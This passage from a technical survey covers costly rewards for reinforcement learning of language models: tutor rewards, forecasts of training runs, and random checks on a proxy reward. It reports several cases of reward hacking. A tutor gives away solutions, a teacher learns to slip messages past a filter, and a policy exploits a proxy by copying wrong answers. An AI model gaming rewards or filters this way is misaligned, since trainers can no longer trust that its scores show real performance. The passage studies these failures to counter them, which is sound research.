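During the final test, the student can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's, so the tutor can't raise the reward by stating facts for the student to copy. But without a further rule, the tutor still gave away solutions in 61% of conversations. Its measured gain was the same as that of a tutor that held back, so the reward didn't discourage this. Macina and colleagues therefore use a judge to check each conversation and replace the reward with a penalty if the tutor gives away the solution or makes a factual mistake.

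*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a teacher with a simpler reward, which is a student's accuracy with the conversation in its context minus its accuracy without it. The simulated students have different preferences, such as for a plan or an explanation of a specific mistake. A filter blocks any teacher message that reveals the final answer or doesn't suit the student's preference. A 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 36% of the test problems alone, 48.6% with help from an untrained teacher and 69.0% with help from the trained one. Some of this gain comes from the teacher learning to get messages past the filter, since a blocked message can't help the student. With a teacher trained only on students that had no preferences, the student solved 52.0%.

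These rewards take more compute than a forward pass because the student has to write its answers. Sixteen answers of 300 tokens would take about 2.4 GPU-seconds at the speed assumed earlier, compared with 58 for a SEAL run. However, these rewards provide no evidence about lasting changes, because knowledge in the context disappears with the conversation. SEAL tests what remains in the weights after the passage is gone. A test in context also can't reveal forgetting, or the combined effect of more text than the student can read at once.

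### Predicting how a run will end

Another approach is to train or prompt a model to predict the result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models such as o3 did no better than random guessing at picking which of two research ideas would work better. But *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned for such comparisons could match or beat frontier models, and proposed using them as reward models for research agents.

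A predictor can do better if it is given the start of the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with their settings and code, and asked for the rest of the curve. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced error compared with assuming the curve would stay at its last observed value, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. On pretraining losses, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70, hardly better than the 0.66 scored by a curve-fitting program that had no information about the experiment beyond the curve itself. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, while the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably identified runs that would fail.

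These forecasts can already save compute in choosing which run to continue. In ten groups of pretraining runs, Zhao and colleagues simulated stopping every run at 20% and continuing only the one that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final result and the best in its group was within 1% of the group's range, and the procedure used about two-thirds less compute than finishing every run. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, choosing by forecast was no better than choosing the current leader. The approach has limited benefit as a source of rewards, because stopping every run at 20% reduces compute by at most a factor of five.

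In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to read a machine-learning program and predict its output, including error messages and the validation score, without running it. The predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of new programs. Copying the score of the most similar known program came that close for 55.6%, so much of the apparent accuracy comes from knowing what scores are usual on a task. All 17 test tasks had appeared in training.

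This predictor also required a lot of computation up front. It learned from 497,056 programs that agents had already run, which would have taken about 8,300 hours at an average of one minute each. Ko and colleagues used it to guide a search, where it raised average performance by up to 22.1%. The search still ran a program when the predictor's confidence was low or the predicted score would be the best so far. A predictor has to be more reliable for reinforcement learning, because every update moves the policy toward outputs that the predictor rates highly.

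### Predictors under a changing policy

A predictor can lose much of its accuracy on runs that differ from its training data. One that Zhao and colleagues retrained scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same experiment, but 0.28 when it didn't. More data didn't always fix this. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to forecast runs, its forecasts of reward curves got worse as they added public runs. Without descriptions of the experiments, its score fell from −0.08 to −0.64.

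Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, tested predictions as the reward itself. Their policy, much like the one Si and colleagues trained, proposes changes to a language model's architecture or training. They estimate that training one 486-million-parameter model takes 45 GPU-hours. A reinforcement learning run of 100 updates with 256 proposals each would need 25,600 such experiments, or 1.15 million GPU-hours, and cost over $16 million.

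Instead of a full training run, a frozen language model reads the results of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each new proposal would improve on the standard setup. The trainer scales the predictions so that different tasks are comparable and caps extreme values. It also adds a bonus for kinds of change that are rare among the proposals in a group and ranks repeated ideas below all valid new ones. These last two rules discourage the policy from settling on one safe idea, as Si and colleagues' policy did.

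The policy can over-optimize these predictions, just as it can a reward model's scores. Lin and colleagues found that with only the original 100 records, the predictor's ranking of the current policy's proposals eventually became worse than random.

The remedy is to pause training periodically, run some of the proposals with the highest predictions, and add the real results to the predictor's prompt. The number of real experiments depends on how often training pauses, not on how many proposals the policy generates. These updates largely preserved the predictor's ranking ability.

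The table gives the average real gain of four proposals for each situation in tasks the policy had not trained on. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text for ordinary language models and in hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models, which don't write text strictly from left to right.

| Source of proposals | Ordinary models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | −4.2 |
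| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on successful proposals | −23.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on predicted rewards | 17.1 | 7.1 |

Every number comes from real training runs, so the policy didn't merely learn to score well with its predictor. Generating its data also cost 33% less than generating the 300 results. However, in one-to-one comparisons on ordinary models, the policy beat GPT-6-sol with the 300 results only 51.7% of the time, so its higher average came from larger wins rather than more frequent ones. About 39% of its proposals for these models made them worse.

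### Paying for only some of the true rewards

A trainer can also score every rollout with a free proxy reward and compute the true reward for only a small random sample. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a task where the true reward was easy to compute, so the method could be compared with checking every rollout. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved short arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward was based on a small model's estimate of whether the response was correct, and half on whether the response agreed with the classmate.

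If the trainer only replaces the proxy reward with the true reward on checked responses, the model still has a strong incentive to exploit the proxy. Suppose a response copies the classmate's wrong answer and gets a proxy reward of 0.8. If the trainer checks 5% of responses and gives 0 to wrong ones, the average reward for this response is still $0.95\times0.8=0.76$.

The correction is to make each check count for the responses that went unchecked. If $\tilde Y$ is the proxy reward, $Y$ the true reward, $\rho$ the share of responses checked, and $V$ is 1 for a checked response and 0 otherwise, the trainer uses

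$$r=\tilde Y+\frac{V}{\rho}\,(Y-\tilde Y)$$

The wrong answer now gets a reward of 0.8 when unchecked and $0.8-0.8/0.05=-15.2$ when checked. Its average reward is $0.95\times0.8-0.05\times15.2=0$, which is its true reward. The correction works for any proxy, however biased, as long as the checks are random and correct.

Wang compared several rewards in 39 training runs of 25,600 responses each, with three runs per setting. The untrained model was right about 80% of the time.

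| Reward | Responses checked | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 31.8% | 40.6% |
| Proxy with a ten times larger KL penalty | 0 | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| Truth if checked, otherwise proxy | 1,242 | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| Truth if checked, otherwise proxy | 5,145 | 44.8% | 63.7% |
| Checked responses only, reweighted | 1,288 | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Corrected proxy | 1,263 | 96.5% | 93.8% |
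| Corrected proxy, adjusted during training | 1,288 | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Truth for every response | 25,600 | 98.2% | 96.7% |

With the proxy alone, the model learned to copy the classmate almost every time. Checking 5% of responses and weighting those checks correctly prevented this, and by the end worked as well as checking every response. Replacing the proxy with checks but without this weighting failed even when 20% of responses were checked. Egashira and colleagues' experiments had the same weakness because they counted every step with the flawed checker in full. This may explain why they sometimes needed a perfect checker every second step.

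The proxy contributed less than the checks did. Training on the checked responses alone reached 97.5%, so the proxy mainly made learning faster. Wang also used 4,096 checked responses to build the proxy, which brings the total for the best method at a 5% checking rate to 5,384 checks. Training only on checked responses at a 20% rate used 5,060 checks, and its average accuracy during training was slightly lower, at 93.6% compared with 94.9%.

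Checking 5% of the 1,024 rollouts in the worked step would reduce the number of SEAL training runs to about 51 and their GPU time from 16 hours to about 50 minutes. With 25-minute experiments on eight GPUs, GPU time would fall from 3,400 hours to about 170. But dividing by 0.05 multiplies any random error in a checked score by 20, so a 10-point error in a SEAL test score would become a 200-point error in the reward. The arithmetic checker made no such errors, but a full-evaluation reward would probably need a higher checking rate, more test questions or a proxy that is already close to the true score.

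Which rollouts to check depends on the purpose of the checks. Lin and colleagues run the proposals with the highest predictions, which quickly finds serious overestimates but can't correct the average reward, because promising proposals whose predictions are too low never get tested. Random checks do correct the average, but they use many runs on proposals that nobody would have chosen. A trainer can combine the two by checking highly rated rollouts more often, provided that every rollout has some chance of being checked and the formula divides by that rollout's own probability of being checked.
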